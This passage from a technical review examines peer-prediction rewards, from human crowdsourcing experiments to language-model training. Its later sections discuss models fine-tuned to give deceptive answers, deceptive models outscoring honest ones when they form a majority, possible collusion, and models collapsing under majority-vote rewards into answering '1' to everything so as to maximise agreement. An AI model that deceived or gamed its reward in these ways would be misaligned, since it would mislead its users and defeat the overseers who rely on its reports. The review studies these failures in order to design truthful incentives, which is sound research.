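Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, examined this variability by simulating several rewards on three million assessments from the edX course platform. Correlated agreement varied the least, so leaving out noise probably did not favour it over the others, although the omission did make learning look easier under all of them. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, propose judging such rewards on measurement integrity, a property related to the fairness of the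 payments agents actually receive, as well as on robustness to strategic reporting.

Shnayder and Parkes also found that effort brought relatively little gain under every reward they tested, because peers often disagreed. The replicator study subtracted nothing from truthful agents' rewards for the effort of forming an opinion. Subtracting 0.01 per task in W2b would mean that truthful reporting spreads under correlated agreement only if more than 22% of the population is already truthful, so its basin of attraction would no longer be full.

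The random starts also favoured truth. When eight strategies receive random shares, the chance that one particular constant strategy starts with more than 90% of the population is one in ten million. So almost none of the simulations for questions with three or more grades can have started with nearly everyone giving the same grade, where learning is slowest.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes ended by calling for tests with real people, and one such test already existed for the older rewards. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the main experiment, 1,988 workers played 861 games.

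The workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween. A group visits a house of type A or type B, with equal probability, and each child secretly receives a sweet. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at type A and 70% at type B, and the rest are gummy bears. A clown then asks each child which sweet it received and pays according to everyone's claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that nobody could check.

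Players had to pass a quiz before starting. They stayed with the same partners throughout, could not communicate, and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. In the first treatment, the payment depended on the claim of one randomly chosen partner.

| | Partner claims M&M's | Partner claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
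| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

In the first treatment, truthful reporting was an equilibrium and paid $0.91 per round on average, but if everyone always claimed M&M's, they each earned $1.50. The second treatment paid $1.50 for any match and $0.10 otherwise, so that neither sweet stood out. The third and fourth used Jurca–Faltings rules, which compare each player with three partners. In the third, everyone making the same claim was not an equilibrium. In the fourth, it was an equilibrium but paid only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for truthful reporting. In the fifth, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round.

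A player who receives M&M's and claims M&M's could be following the truthful strategy or always claiming M&M's, so Gao and colleagues inferred strategies from whole sequences of claims. They used a hidden Markov model, in which each player follows one of a few unseen strategies at a time and switches between them with fixed probabilities. A strategy consists of two numbers, the probabilities of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and after receiving a gummy bear. They fitted the model with four strategies per treatment, without specifying in advance what the strategies were. In the first treatment, one fitted strategy was 0.99 and 0.04, which is almost exactly truthful, and another was 1.00 and 0.99, which is effectively always claiming M&M's. Gao and colleagues then estimated the most likely sequence of strategies for each player. A simpler method, which looked for an equilibrium that matched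 all of a group's later claims, gave almost identical results.

| Treatment | Players and rounds | Groups in an uninformative equilibrium at the end | Groups in the truthful equilibrium at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One partner, M&M's pay most | 3 players, 20 rounds | About 46% all claiming M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| 2. One partner, equal pay for both sweets | 3 players, 20 rounds | 36% all claiming gummy bears | Under 4% |
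| 3. Unanimity not an equilibrium | 4 players, 20 rounds | Under 5% with one constant dissenter, 11% claiming at random | None |
| 4. Unanimity pays little | 4 players, 30 rounds | Under 2% all claiming M&M's | None |

In the first treatment, the share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players used that strategy throughout, and another third switched to it. Players earned $1.13 per round on average, more than the $0.91 they would have expected if everyone had been truthful.

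The payment table helps explain the direction of this movement. If more than 21% of partners always claim M&M's and the rest are truthful, a player with a gummy bear earns more by claiming M&M's. A third of the players claimed M&M's from start to finish, so the population began outside the basin of truth. In the second treatment, the thresholds are 15% for always claiming gummy bears and 25% for always claiming M&M's. The gummy bear threshold is lower because gummy bears make up 55% of the sweets. This fits the players' choice of gummy bears, and in an exit survey players explained that they had coordinated on gummy bears once they realised that others were more likely to receive them.

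Removing or devaluing the unanimous equilibria did not make groups truthful. In the third treatment, the replicator equation has a resting point at which about 98% of claims are the same, similar to the attractors that Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes found. Few groups came close to it. More than half the players guessed almost at random, perhaps because they could not work out the more complicated payment rule. By the end of the fourth treatment, 26% of players always claimed M&M's, but hardly any groups did so unanimously.

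Under flat pay, by contrast, two thirds of players were truthful in every round. Comparing this figure with the table overstates the difference, because a group counts as truthful only if all its members are. If two thirds of individuals are truthful, only about 30% of randomly formed groups of three would be fully truthful. It is fairer to compare individuals. Under peer prediction, about 15% of players stayed truthful throughout in the first treatment, 20% in the third and 16% in the fourth. The gap is still large, but peer prediction may not account for all of it, since players with flat pay also played alone and could not see anyone else's claims, and Gao and colleagues ran the treatments one after another.

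Under the first payment table, flipping is an equilibrium and would have paid $0.94, slightly more than truthful reporting. Yet none of the strategies estimated for the four peer prediction treatments resembled flipping. The only one that did appeared under flat pay, where some players claimed M&M's 16% of the time after receiving M&M's and 96% of the time after receiving a gummy bear. This is some evidence for leaving flipping out of models of human players, who understand what the labels mean.

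Kong and colleagues object that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that the players were told the payments but not that truth-telling was an equilibrium. A real surveyor would have reason to tell them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the first point. Peer prediction could help more where an honest answer takes work, because people on flat pay might then stop making the effort. Gao and colleagues also note that playing repeatedly with fixed partners creates a larger game with its own equilibria, and suggest reshuffling the groups every round.

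### A counting task without coordination

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, gave Mechanical Turk workers the more tedious job of counting the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. To create a bias, the researchers wrote in some instructions that images contained 60 devices on average. Other instructions gave the correct figure or none. The analysis included only workers who had not done the task before, and they did not see others' individual answers.

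Peer confirmation paid $0.01 plus a $0.04 bonus for an answer within one of another worker's, which is output agreement with some tolerance. The Peer Truth Serum also pays for matches, but its bonus is inversely proportional to how common the answer is expected to be. In the simplified version for workers, a match near the suggested figure earned $0.01 and any other match earned $0.06. The Bayesian Truth Serum also required workers to forecast other people's answers. The table below shows how far the average answer was from 34.

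| Bonus | No figure suggested | 60 suggested | 34 suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, flat $0.05 | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Vague promise for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Peer confirmation | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

The Peer Truth Serum significantly reduced the error under the misleading suggestion, by about 85% compared with flat pay (p = 0.009). Its advantage over peer confirmation was less certain (p = 0.06), and peer confirmation did not significantly improve on flat pay. Results from another group, which received a flat $0.01, complicate the comparison. Its error was 2.84 with 60 suggested and 0.15 with no suggestion, both smaller than under peer confirmation. The error was also measured on the average answer, so it cannot distinguish careful counts from careless ones whose errors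 cancel out.

The workers evidently did not coordinate on the suggested figure of 60. If they had all answered 60, the average would have been off by 26. Under peer confirmation, the average was off by 3.34, even though agreeing on 60 would have earned everyone the full bonus. The error would be the same if about 13% of workers had answered 60 and the rest had been right on average.

The larger number of possible answers may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, as Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes suggest, but neither experiment varied this number alone. The suggested figure also gave workers an obvious number to agree on, despite the many alternatives.

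Repetition seems at least as important. Faltings and colleagues objected that Gao's players faced a repeated game without real effort, which is far from normal crowd work. Their own workers answered only once, so they could not learn what others did. The closest comparison in Gao's trick-or-treat experiment is the start of the game, when only 8% of groups in the first treatment were in the M&M's equilibrium. That share rose by 38 percentage points as players gained experience. The repeated game is more relevant to learners that receive thousands of rewards from the same peers, although its low effort and binary answers may have made coordination unusually easy.

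Neither experiment used correlated agreement, the reward that performed best in the simulations. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), describes a 2020 forecasting trial in which one group's pay combined correlated agreement with scoring against actual outcomes. The average forecast in every group was worse than a random guesser's, so the trial provides no convincing evidence for or against the incentives.

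## Language models updated on peer-prediction scores

In the simulated populations and the trick-or-treat game, all participants could adapt to one another. A developer who trains a language model on peer prediction scores can instead keep the peers fixed and let only one model learn. With the same reward and starting behaviour, the two setups can lead to opposite outcomes.

### Fixed peers and peers that learn

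Under the scoring-rule method, the earlier reviewer that reported only one in five of the errors it saw drifted towards always saying "no error", because its peer was also learning and had the same habit. If the peer had been a fixed, truthful model, reporting a detected error would have earned a higher reward than hiding it, and training would have made the reviewer truthful.

When the peers are fixed, the reward for each strategy stays the same throughout training, and the learner settles on the best reply to the peers' reports. If the peers are truthful, the learner therefore becomes truthful under any reward that makes truth a strict equilibrium, provided it finds its best reply. Under correlated agreement, if the peers flip their reports, the learner does too. When the peers also learn, each agent's reward changes as the others change, and the outcome depends on the basin of attraction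 in which the group starts.

Some training schemes fall between keeping peers fixed and having them learn together. A developer might hold the peers fixed for a while, replace them with copies of the newly trained model, and repeat. Over many rounds of replacement, the group behaves like peers that learn together. A reviewer that faced copies of itself would report fewer errors after each replacement.

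### Three judges and a generator

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the peers adapt. One language model, the generator, answers questions. Several others, the judges, each label an answer "correct" or "incorrect", and each judge receives the determinant reward summed over its peers. The generator is told to give either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, and it is rewarded when the judges' majority verdict matches that instruction.

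The method leaves the models' weights alone. It first extracts the probability with which each judge would call each answer correct, and then updates these probabilities. The updates for a whole benchmark take under 20 seconds on a single older graphics card. They use online mirror descent, which for probabilities takes the form

new π(v) ∝ old π(v) · exp(η · ∂u/∂π(v)),

where π(v) is the judge's probability of giving verdict v on a particular answer, u is its expected reward, and η is the step size. This is multiplicative weights with the slope of the reward in place of a strategy's payoff. All judges update in every iteration, so each one faces peers that are changing too.

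This scheme gives the judge a separate probability for each question, so the judge can adapt to each one. This departs from the theory behind the determinant reward. Kong's theorem, which Chen and colleagues adapt, assumes that an agent applies one strategy to every task. They consider this assumption reasonable because the tasks are alike and offer nothing task-specific to adapt to.

A short calculation shows what such judges learn. Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities with which two judges call answer k correct. If they report independently, the expected determinant for a block of answers is

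Σ (pₖ − pₗ)(qₖ − qₗ), summed over all pairs of answers k and l in the block.

The slope for pₖ is therefore the block size times the difference between qₖ and the peer's average for the block, multiplied by the expected determinant of the other block. Suppose the peer gives the four answers in a block probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85% and 70% of being correct. The average is 85%, so the slopes are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.6 times the other block's expected determinant. If that determinant is positive, training makes the judge less likely to call the fourth answer correct, even though the peer gives it a 70% chance of being correct.

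Judges who agree on everything earn the most when they call exactly half of each block correct. With four answers per block, the determinant is 2 × 2 = 4 if they call two answers correct, 3 × 1 = 3 if they call three correct, and zero if they call all four correct. Perfectly accurate judges would therefore often earn nothing when the generator is good. They earn a reward only if both blocks of a batch contain a mixture of right and wrong answers, which happens only about 12% of the time when 90% of the generator's answers are right. The strategies in Frongillo's examples, which depend on the whole batch, exploit the same feature of the reward.

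### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove two results about learning. Both rely on a restriction of the set of policies to a neighbourhood of a reference policy π*:

‖π − π*‖ < δ.

Their example of a reference policy is truthful reporting. They suggest enforcing the restriction by starting from a model that already behaves like π* and limiting how much each update can change it.

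The first result bounds a judge's regret after T iterations. With a suitable step size,

regret ≤ (√2/(√2 − 1)) · M · √(2K · KL(π*‖π₁) · T),

where M limits the steepness of the reward, K is the number of tasks, and KL(π*‖π₁) measures how far the initial policy π₁ is from the best one. Regret per iteration therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The bound suggests that a bad start does little harm. For a judge that initially gives the best verdict on a question a probability of 1%, the KL term is 4.6. For one that starts at 50%, it is 0.69, so the bound for the bad start is only 2.6 times as large.

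That conclusion conflicts with the very slow start under the determinant reward in the two-signal model because it assumes that the reward is concave near the truthful policy. For a concave reward, the current slope multiplied by the remaining distance is at least as large as the remaining gain, so a learner that follows the slope cannot miss a large gain. But an agent that reports truthfully with probability x, and otherwise gives a fixed answer, earns a reward proportional to x², which is convex even at x = 1. At x = 0.9, that product is still 95% of the remaining gain, so the argument could still hold with a slightly larger constant, but at x = 0.01 it is only 2%.

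The second result concerns last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policies themselves settle down and not only their averages. If the step size ηₜ shrinks like 1/tᵖ, with p between ½ and 1, the judges' policies converge with probability one to what Chen and colleagues call the unique equilibrium of the game. The proof tracks E, the total divergence of the judges' current policies from π*, and shows that

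Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ − μηₜ‖πₜ − π*‖² + Cηₜ²

for positive constants μ and C. The last term adds up to a finite amount over all iterations because p exceeds ½. The step sizes themselves add up to infinity because p is below 1. If the policies stayed away from π*, the middle term would eventually push E below zero, which is impossible.

The middle term requires the slope of the reward to always point towards π*, and more strongly the further away the judges are. Chen and colleagues derive a weak form of this condition from concavity, then use the strict form without proving it separately. The strict form is plausible near truthful reporting, but it fails when every judge gives constant reports, because all the slopes are zero while the distance from truthful reporting is not. It also fails when all judges flip their reports, since that is another equilibrium. Their proof that truthful reporting is dominant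 allows ties for relabelled reports, so the equilibrium can be unique only inside the neighbourhood.

The theorem thus describes judges that start near truthful reporting and return to it after small departures. It does not show that judges giving constant reports would stop doing so, because it does not cover their policies.

### The benchmark results

The experiments used three models with about seven billion parameters each as judges: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also the generator. The judges made ten updates on batches of eight questions, with a constant step size of 0.1 instead of the shrinking one in the last-iterate theorem. The questions came from ARC (school science, with an easy and a challenging part), MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (very difficult science questions).

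Chen and colleagues compared the judges' majority vote after the updates with four baselines. The baselines ranked the possible answers by the probability of generating them, by the probability of judging them correct, by a product of the two, or by a game that rewards agreement between a generator and a single judge. In each case, the three models then voted. The following table shows the percentage of correct answers for each method and for the best single judge before any updates.

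| Benchmark | Strongest baseline | Best single judge before updates | Majority after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.61 | 90.43 | 91.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.03 | 82.91 | 87.01 |
| MMLU | 59.98 | 62.72 | 70.73 |
| GPQA | 18.08 | 17.41 | 22.54 |

The improvement over the strongest baseline was 9.0 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and 10.8 on MMLU. The improvement over the best single judge was 4.1 and 8.0 points, respectively. On the two ARC sets and MMLU, Qwen2.5 was much more accurate than the other judges at the start, so two weaker models could outvote it under a simple majority. The GPQA figures are hard to interpret because they are all below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

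The weaker judges improved the most. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen rose from 42.38% to 69.04% on MMLU, so it must have changed its answer on at least a quarter of the questions. The update for a question uses only the judges' probabilities, without querying the model again, so any new information about that question must have come from the peers, although Chen and colleagues say that the reward brings out the models' latent abilities. If a judge's original verdict is its signal, a judge that becomes more accurate by adopting its peers' view also becomes less truthful in the sense used here. The gain is therefore better evidence that the judges pooled what they knew than that they learned to report their own signals.

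A printed example of eight questions shows how accuracy can rise while reports become less informative. Before the updates, the majority verdict was right for five of the eight answers, and the judges disagreed on three. Afterwards, two of the three judges called every answer correct. The majority was then right six times, because six of the answers were correct, but it accepted a wrong answer that it had previously rejected. A judge with a constant report makes every determinant zero, however the questions are split into blocks, so all three judges would receive zero reward. The underlying probabilities may still have differed between questions. Chen and colleagues report accuracy but not how often each judge said "correct", so it is unclear how common this pattern was.

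The three judges may also share errors. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' signals are independent given the right answer, because each model works separately. But models with similar training can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. Two of the judges are Qwen models, and one is the same model as the generator whose answers it assesses. The reward is the same whether the judges agree because of shared knowledge or a shared mistake.

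Finally, the experiment had no baseline in which the three judges were updated in the same way but with a simpler peer reward, such as output agreement. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the determinant reward from the effect of letting three models adjust to one another. Ten updates are also too few to show where the judges would settle.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

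A different kind of reward is necessary when the answers are paragraphs of reasoning, because two long texts almost never match exactly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ask how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. A third model, the expert, supplies the predictions. The score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

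where the source is the model being scored and the target is its peer. The total runs over all pairs of participants and over all experts if there are several.

For the first probability, the expert model receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The program then measures the probability of the target's actual answer as a continuation. The second calculation leaves out the source's answers. In an example about legal evidence, the log-probability of the target's answer is −309.0 without the source's answer and −325.4 with it. The source therefore scores −16.4 on this pair, because its answer made the target's answer less probable.

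If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Processing an answer cannot increase mutual information, so withholding or distorting information cannot raise the average score. Qiu and colleagues use this result to prove that honest reporting by participants and experts is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. Reversible relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, so flipping answers can score as well as honest reporting, as it does under the determinant reward. A second theorem allows the models to hold different prior beliefs, if enough participants and experts are drawn from a common population.

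The proof requires an expert that accounts for how the participants report. In any other equilibrium, the expert must treat distorted answers as distorted, which a frozen expert might not do. The averages below, calculated by hand in natural logarithms for the two-signal world W2a, show how much this matters. They compare an expert that always treats reports as honest with one that has learned the actual reporting pattern.

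| Reports | Expert expects honesty | Expert has learned the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Source flips, target truthful | −0.411 | 0.127 |
| Both flip | 0.141 | 0.127 |
| Both always report 0 | 0.473 | 0 |

When the expert's predictions always assume honest reports, constant reports earn almost four times as much reward as truthful ones. The expert assigns a low probability to each 0 from the target, and seeing the source's 0 raises that probability. The scoring-rule method, which also relies on a fixed table of probabilities, has the same weakness. An expert that has learned the pattern already predicts the 0, so the source's report adds nothing. In the experiments, the expert has some chance to recognise such a pattern from the three earlier questions, but its weights never change.

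### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training signal by first fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters on 50,000 model-generated deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy with peer prediction scores from SmolLM-135M, an expert with 135 million parameters. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 on subjects such as mathematics, science and law, rewritten to require free-form answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

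For each question, several models wrote answers, and the program selected those with the highest and lowest scores. This produced 120,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one.

The original model answered 50.80% of the questions correctly. The next table shows its accuracy after three amounts of deceptive training, each followed by 6,400 steps of training on the pairs.

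| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after training on pairs | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues describe this as recovering most of the loss, though the retrained models remained 3.1 to 7.6 percentage points below the original. Most of the gain came in the first 1,600 steps, and accuracy then levelled off with no noticeable decline.

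They compared this with pairs chosen by a judge model that graded each answer from 1 to 10. Training on the judge's grades restored less accuracy than training on the peer prediction score, whether the judge was the same 0.135-billion-parameter model or Mistral-7B, which is about fifty times as large. A small model that cannot solve a problem may still identify which of two solutions makes a third more predictable.

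The peers could not respond to the learner, because the program scored all 120,000 pairs before training on them began and no other model changed. The learner's new answers never affected the scores, so it could not discover new kinds of answers that the expert would overrate. Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the score withstands optimisation pressure, but a fixed set of pairs applies much less pressure than a reward that the model can try to raise with every new answer.

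The experiment seems to show mainly that the score can undo deception. Qiu and colleagues observe that the same training had little effect on models that had not been made deceptive. In a separate test with honest and deceptive versions of the same model, a 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored the honest version higher on 72% to 80% of questions when the participants were much larger than the expert. The scores were less effective at separating right answers from wrong ones. Those from a 0.135-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness across participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figure to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, which tends to reduce correlations.

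The choice of expert can even make the reward tend to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The correlation between score and correctness rose to 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, then fell to −0.04 with three billion parameters and −0.16 with seven billion. For direct grading, the correlation with a seven-billion-parameter judge was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of small experts by comparing them to a juror who cannot work out the case alone and so depends more on a witness. This comparison explains why a stronger expert learns less from the source's answer, but not why its scores would be higher for wrong answers. A developer would therefore have to test each expert on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

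The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged both by subject area, the correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

### When deceivers are in the majority

The guarantees for this score cover a single agent deviating while the others stay honest. To test more deceivers, Qiu and colleagues prompted four copies of Llama-3.1-8B so that one, two or three of them answered deceptively. They scored the answers with Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) as the expert, and again with SmolLM-360M (0.36 billion). For the smaller expert, they also calculated whether a participant would score higher by answering honestly if the other three answers stayed the same.

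| Deceivers among the four | Higher scores with the 7B expert | Higher scores with the 0.36B expert | Better choice for one participant with the 0.36B expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest participants | Honest participants | Honesty |
| 2 | Deceivers | Honest participants | Honesty |
| 3 | Deceivers | Mixed results | Honesty |

With the larger expert, deceptive participants already scored higher than honest ones when the group was evenly split, with two of each. If the score measured only how much an answer resembled the others, they would have tied, because each participant would have had one other participant of the same kind and two of the other kind. The deceptive answers must therefore have had some other advantage, perhaps because they were easier to predict from one another.

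The last column is the most relevant to learning. It compares two possible answers from the same participant, as a reinforcement-learning algorithm does when it samples several answers and favours the better ones. With the smaller expert, honest answers scored higher on average than deceptive ones even when three of the four participants were deceptive, which suggests that learners starting from a deceptive majority could still move towards honesty. The training pairs instead compare different participants, which gives a less reliable signal because a deceiver among other deceivers may outscore an honest participant even though the deceiver would score higher by answering honestly. Qiu and colleagues did not report the within-participant comparison for the larger expert in this test.

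Another experiment tested whether the score merely favours the type of answer that most participants give. In a population of three honest and three deceptive models from different families, small experts still separated honest from deceptive answers better than large ones. The same pattern appeared with MisleadLM, which became deceptive through training on human feedback rather than by following an instruction to deceive.

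The deceivers in the four-participant test did not coordinate or learn from their scores, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as a study of collusion. Each followed an instruction to write false but convincing answers. Coordination could make a deceptive majority more stable. Deceivers also often contradict one another on free-form questions, which allow many different wrong answers. When the only options are "error" and "no error", deceivers who know the right answer all give the same wrong one.

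In slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues list joint training of sources, targets and experts as future work, along with resistance to collusion. They suggest that large, diverse groups would make collusion harder, but consider this a rule of thumb and not a robust solution.

### Models fine-tuned together

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B at the same time on mathematical problems, without using the correct answers. The models answered each problem in turn, each given the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the group's conclusion. The order of the models changed after every pass through the problems.

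Each earlier answer yᵢ receives a score that resembles the one in Qiu and colleagues' work, except that the model which wrote the answer also supplies the probabilities:

rᵢ = log pᵢ(final answer | question, yᵢ) − log pᵢ(final answer | question).

Each model is trained to reproduce its own answer, not to increase this score. The score sets the weight of the update, 1/(1 + e^(rᵢ/τ)), with τ set to 3. A score of 6 gives a weight of 0.12, a score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −6 gives 0.88. This weighting is meant to change models less if they already agree with the group and move the others towards it. As written, however, the loss function raises the probability of an answer that gives little information about the group's conclusion more than that of an informative one. Repeating such an answer could still help if it incorporates what the model read in its peers' solutions.

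After five passes, accuracy had risen by an average of 3.0 percentage points on SimulEq (simultaneous equations), 2.2 points on the numerical problems in MATH-500, and 4.3 points on MultiArith (arithmetic word problems). Feng, Zhang and colleagues found similar gains with models of three to eight billion parameters. They also reported that ordinary self-training and training on majority answers did not account for the improvement, and that the gains tended to level off with repeated passes.

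These models adapted to one another, but the results cannot show how learners' behaviour develops when they maximise a peer prediction reward, because a higher score led to a smaller update. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which several language models change their weights together to maximise such a reward, although relevant work may have been missed because the field moves quickly.

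## Language models rewarded for matching the majority

The experiments closest to joint training on a peer prediction reward use a single language model. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer receives a reward if it matches the most frequent one. The model's peers are copies of itself, so every update to the model also changes its peers.

### How majority voting corresponds to output agreement

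Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call the method test-time reinforcement learning because it can train a model on test questions without an answer key. The model samples N answers to a question. If y is the most frequent of them,

reward for answer a = 1 if a = y, and 0 otherwise.

If y were the answer of one other sample, chosen at random, the reward would be output agreement. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses both versions. Under output agreement, an answer a earns pₐ on average, where pₐ is the probability that the model gives that answer. A majority vote exaggerates the differences between rewards but keeps the rewards in the same order. Suppose the model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 30%, with the rest scattered among other answers. The two answers earn 0.4 and 0.3 under output agreement, and about 0.83 and 0.17 under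 a vote of 64 samples. For a yes-or-no question and a vote of three, the two rewards produce the same average policy-gradient update.

The replicator equation for one question is therefore

dpₐ/dt = pₐ(pₐ − Σ_b p_b²).

It follows that ln(pₐ/p_b) changes at the rate pₐ − p_b, so whichever answer leads at the start extends its lead. Hwang and Hwang prove that this also holds for softmax policy gradient with weak exploration, where training from almost every starting point ends at the answer that was initially most likely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a similar conclusion for majority voting with a penalty of weight β on departures from the current policy. A fully optimised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), as multiplicative weights would. Actual updates only partly optimise this objective, and their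 theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes.

The two-signal model fits this setting imperfectly. It holds the signals fixed and lets training change only the reports. Here the sampled reasoning corresponds to the signal and the final answer to the report, and each update changes both, so training can make the language model more or less accurate. The copies of the language model also have no separate sources of information, so a misconception in the weights will appear in most samples.

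Open-ended questions have many possible answers, so two wrong samples seldom match by chance. At the start of training, this protects the model from the drift towards constant reports that output agreement causes on binary questions.

The third difference is that a sufficiently confident language model can earn the full reward without giving constant reports. Truthful agents in the two-signal model sometimes disagree because their signals are noisy. Copies of one language model can match every time by settling on a particular answer to each question, a process called sharpening. A fully sharpened model may still give informative answers that vary between questions, yet it earns as much as a model that answers "1" to everything.

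### Early gains in accuracy

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on several sets of test questions. Accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, from 35.6% to 68.1% on the easier AMC competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA's science questions.

A majority vote can be far more accurate than the samples that produce it. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote of 64 samples is right more than 95% of the time. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a general bound. If the correct answer leads every other by at least Δ, the vote of G samples among K possible answers fails with a probability of at most

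(K − 1) · e^(−GΔ²/2).

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes the majority vote more likely to choose it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this bias from the noise of sampling a finite number of answers, and notes that more training data does not necessarily remove the bias.

Zuo and colleagues found that after Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, its single samples were on average more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its initial majority vote. If training on each question had only made the model more likely to give its initial majority answer to that question, its final accuracy could not have exceeded that of the initial majority vote. Training on some questions must therefore have improved the answers to others.

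Part of this improvement probably came from completing answers and formatting them correctly rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so some presumably reached the limit or never stated a result in the expected form. Training on the easiest problems raised accuracy to 71.2% and cut the average length to 624 tokens.

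He et al. selected 32 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's majority answer was usually wrong, and trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the reward favors correct answers.

Zuo and colleagues offer another reason why poor labels do limited damage. When the vote picks a wrong answer, samples with other wrong answers still correctly earn zero. On AIME 2024, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of samples on average. The vote initially chose the right answer for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. About 13% of samples on the mislabelled problems therefore received the wrong reward.

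The 92% figure overstates how good the reward is, because on a mislabelled problem every sample that earns a reward of 1 is wrong. The protection also depends on having many possible answers, because when the only options are "error" and "no error", a mistaken vote gives every sample the wrong reward.

### The later collapse

Longer training on more questions can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematical problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 samples per problem. Accuracy on three separate competition sets roughly doubled, peaking between steps 400 and 600 at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed, while the agreement rate and the model's divergence from its original behaviour jumped. By step 1,200, after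 slightly more than one pass through the data, the model responded to every question with a few incoherent tokens followed by the answer "1".

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports the same failure in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the last 50 steps, the model had reached an uninformative equilibrium of output agreement in which nearly every sample answered "1". That answer was correct for about 2.4% of the questions, which matches the model's final accuracy.

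He and colleagues varied the learning settings and found that nearly all of them led to a decline. Training with the most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The number of problems made a larger difference. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable on sets of up to 128 problems, but agreement and correctness diverged on sets of 512 or more. Across three random seeds, training never collapsed on the 32-problem set and always collapsed on the 512-problem set.

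Repetition cannot explain this, because the model saw each problem about 600 times in the smallest set and barely once in the largest. With 32 problems the agreement rate approached 1, as it does in a collapse, but accuracy on those problems stayed high. A high agreement rate can therefore mean either that the model has become more consistent on each question separately or that it gives the same answer to everything. A developer can tell these apart without an answer key by checking whether answers still differ between questions.

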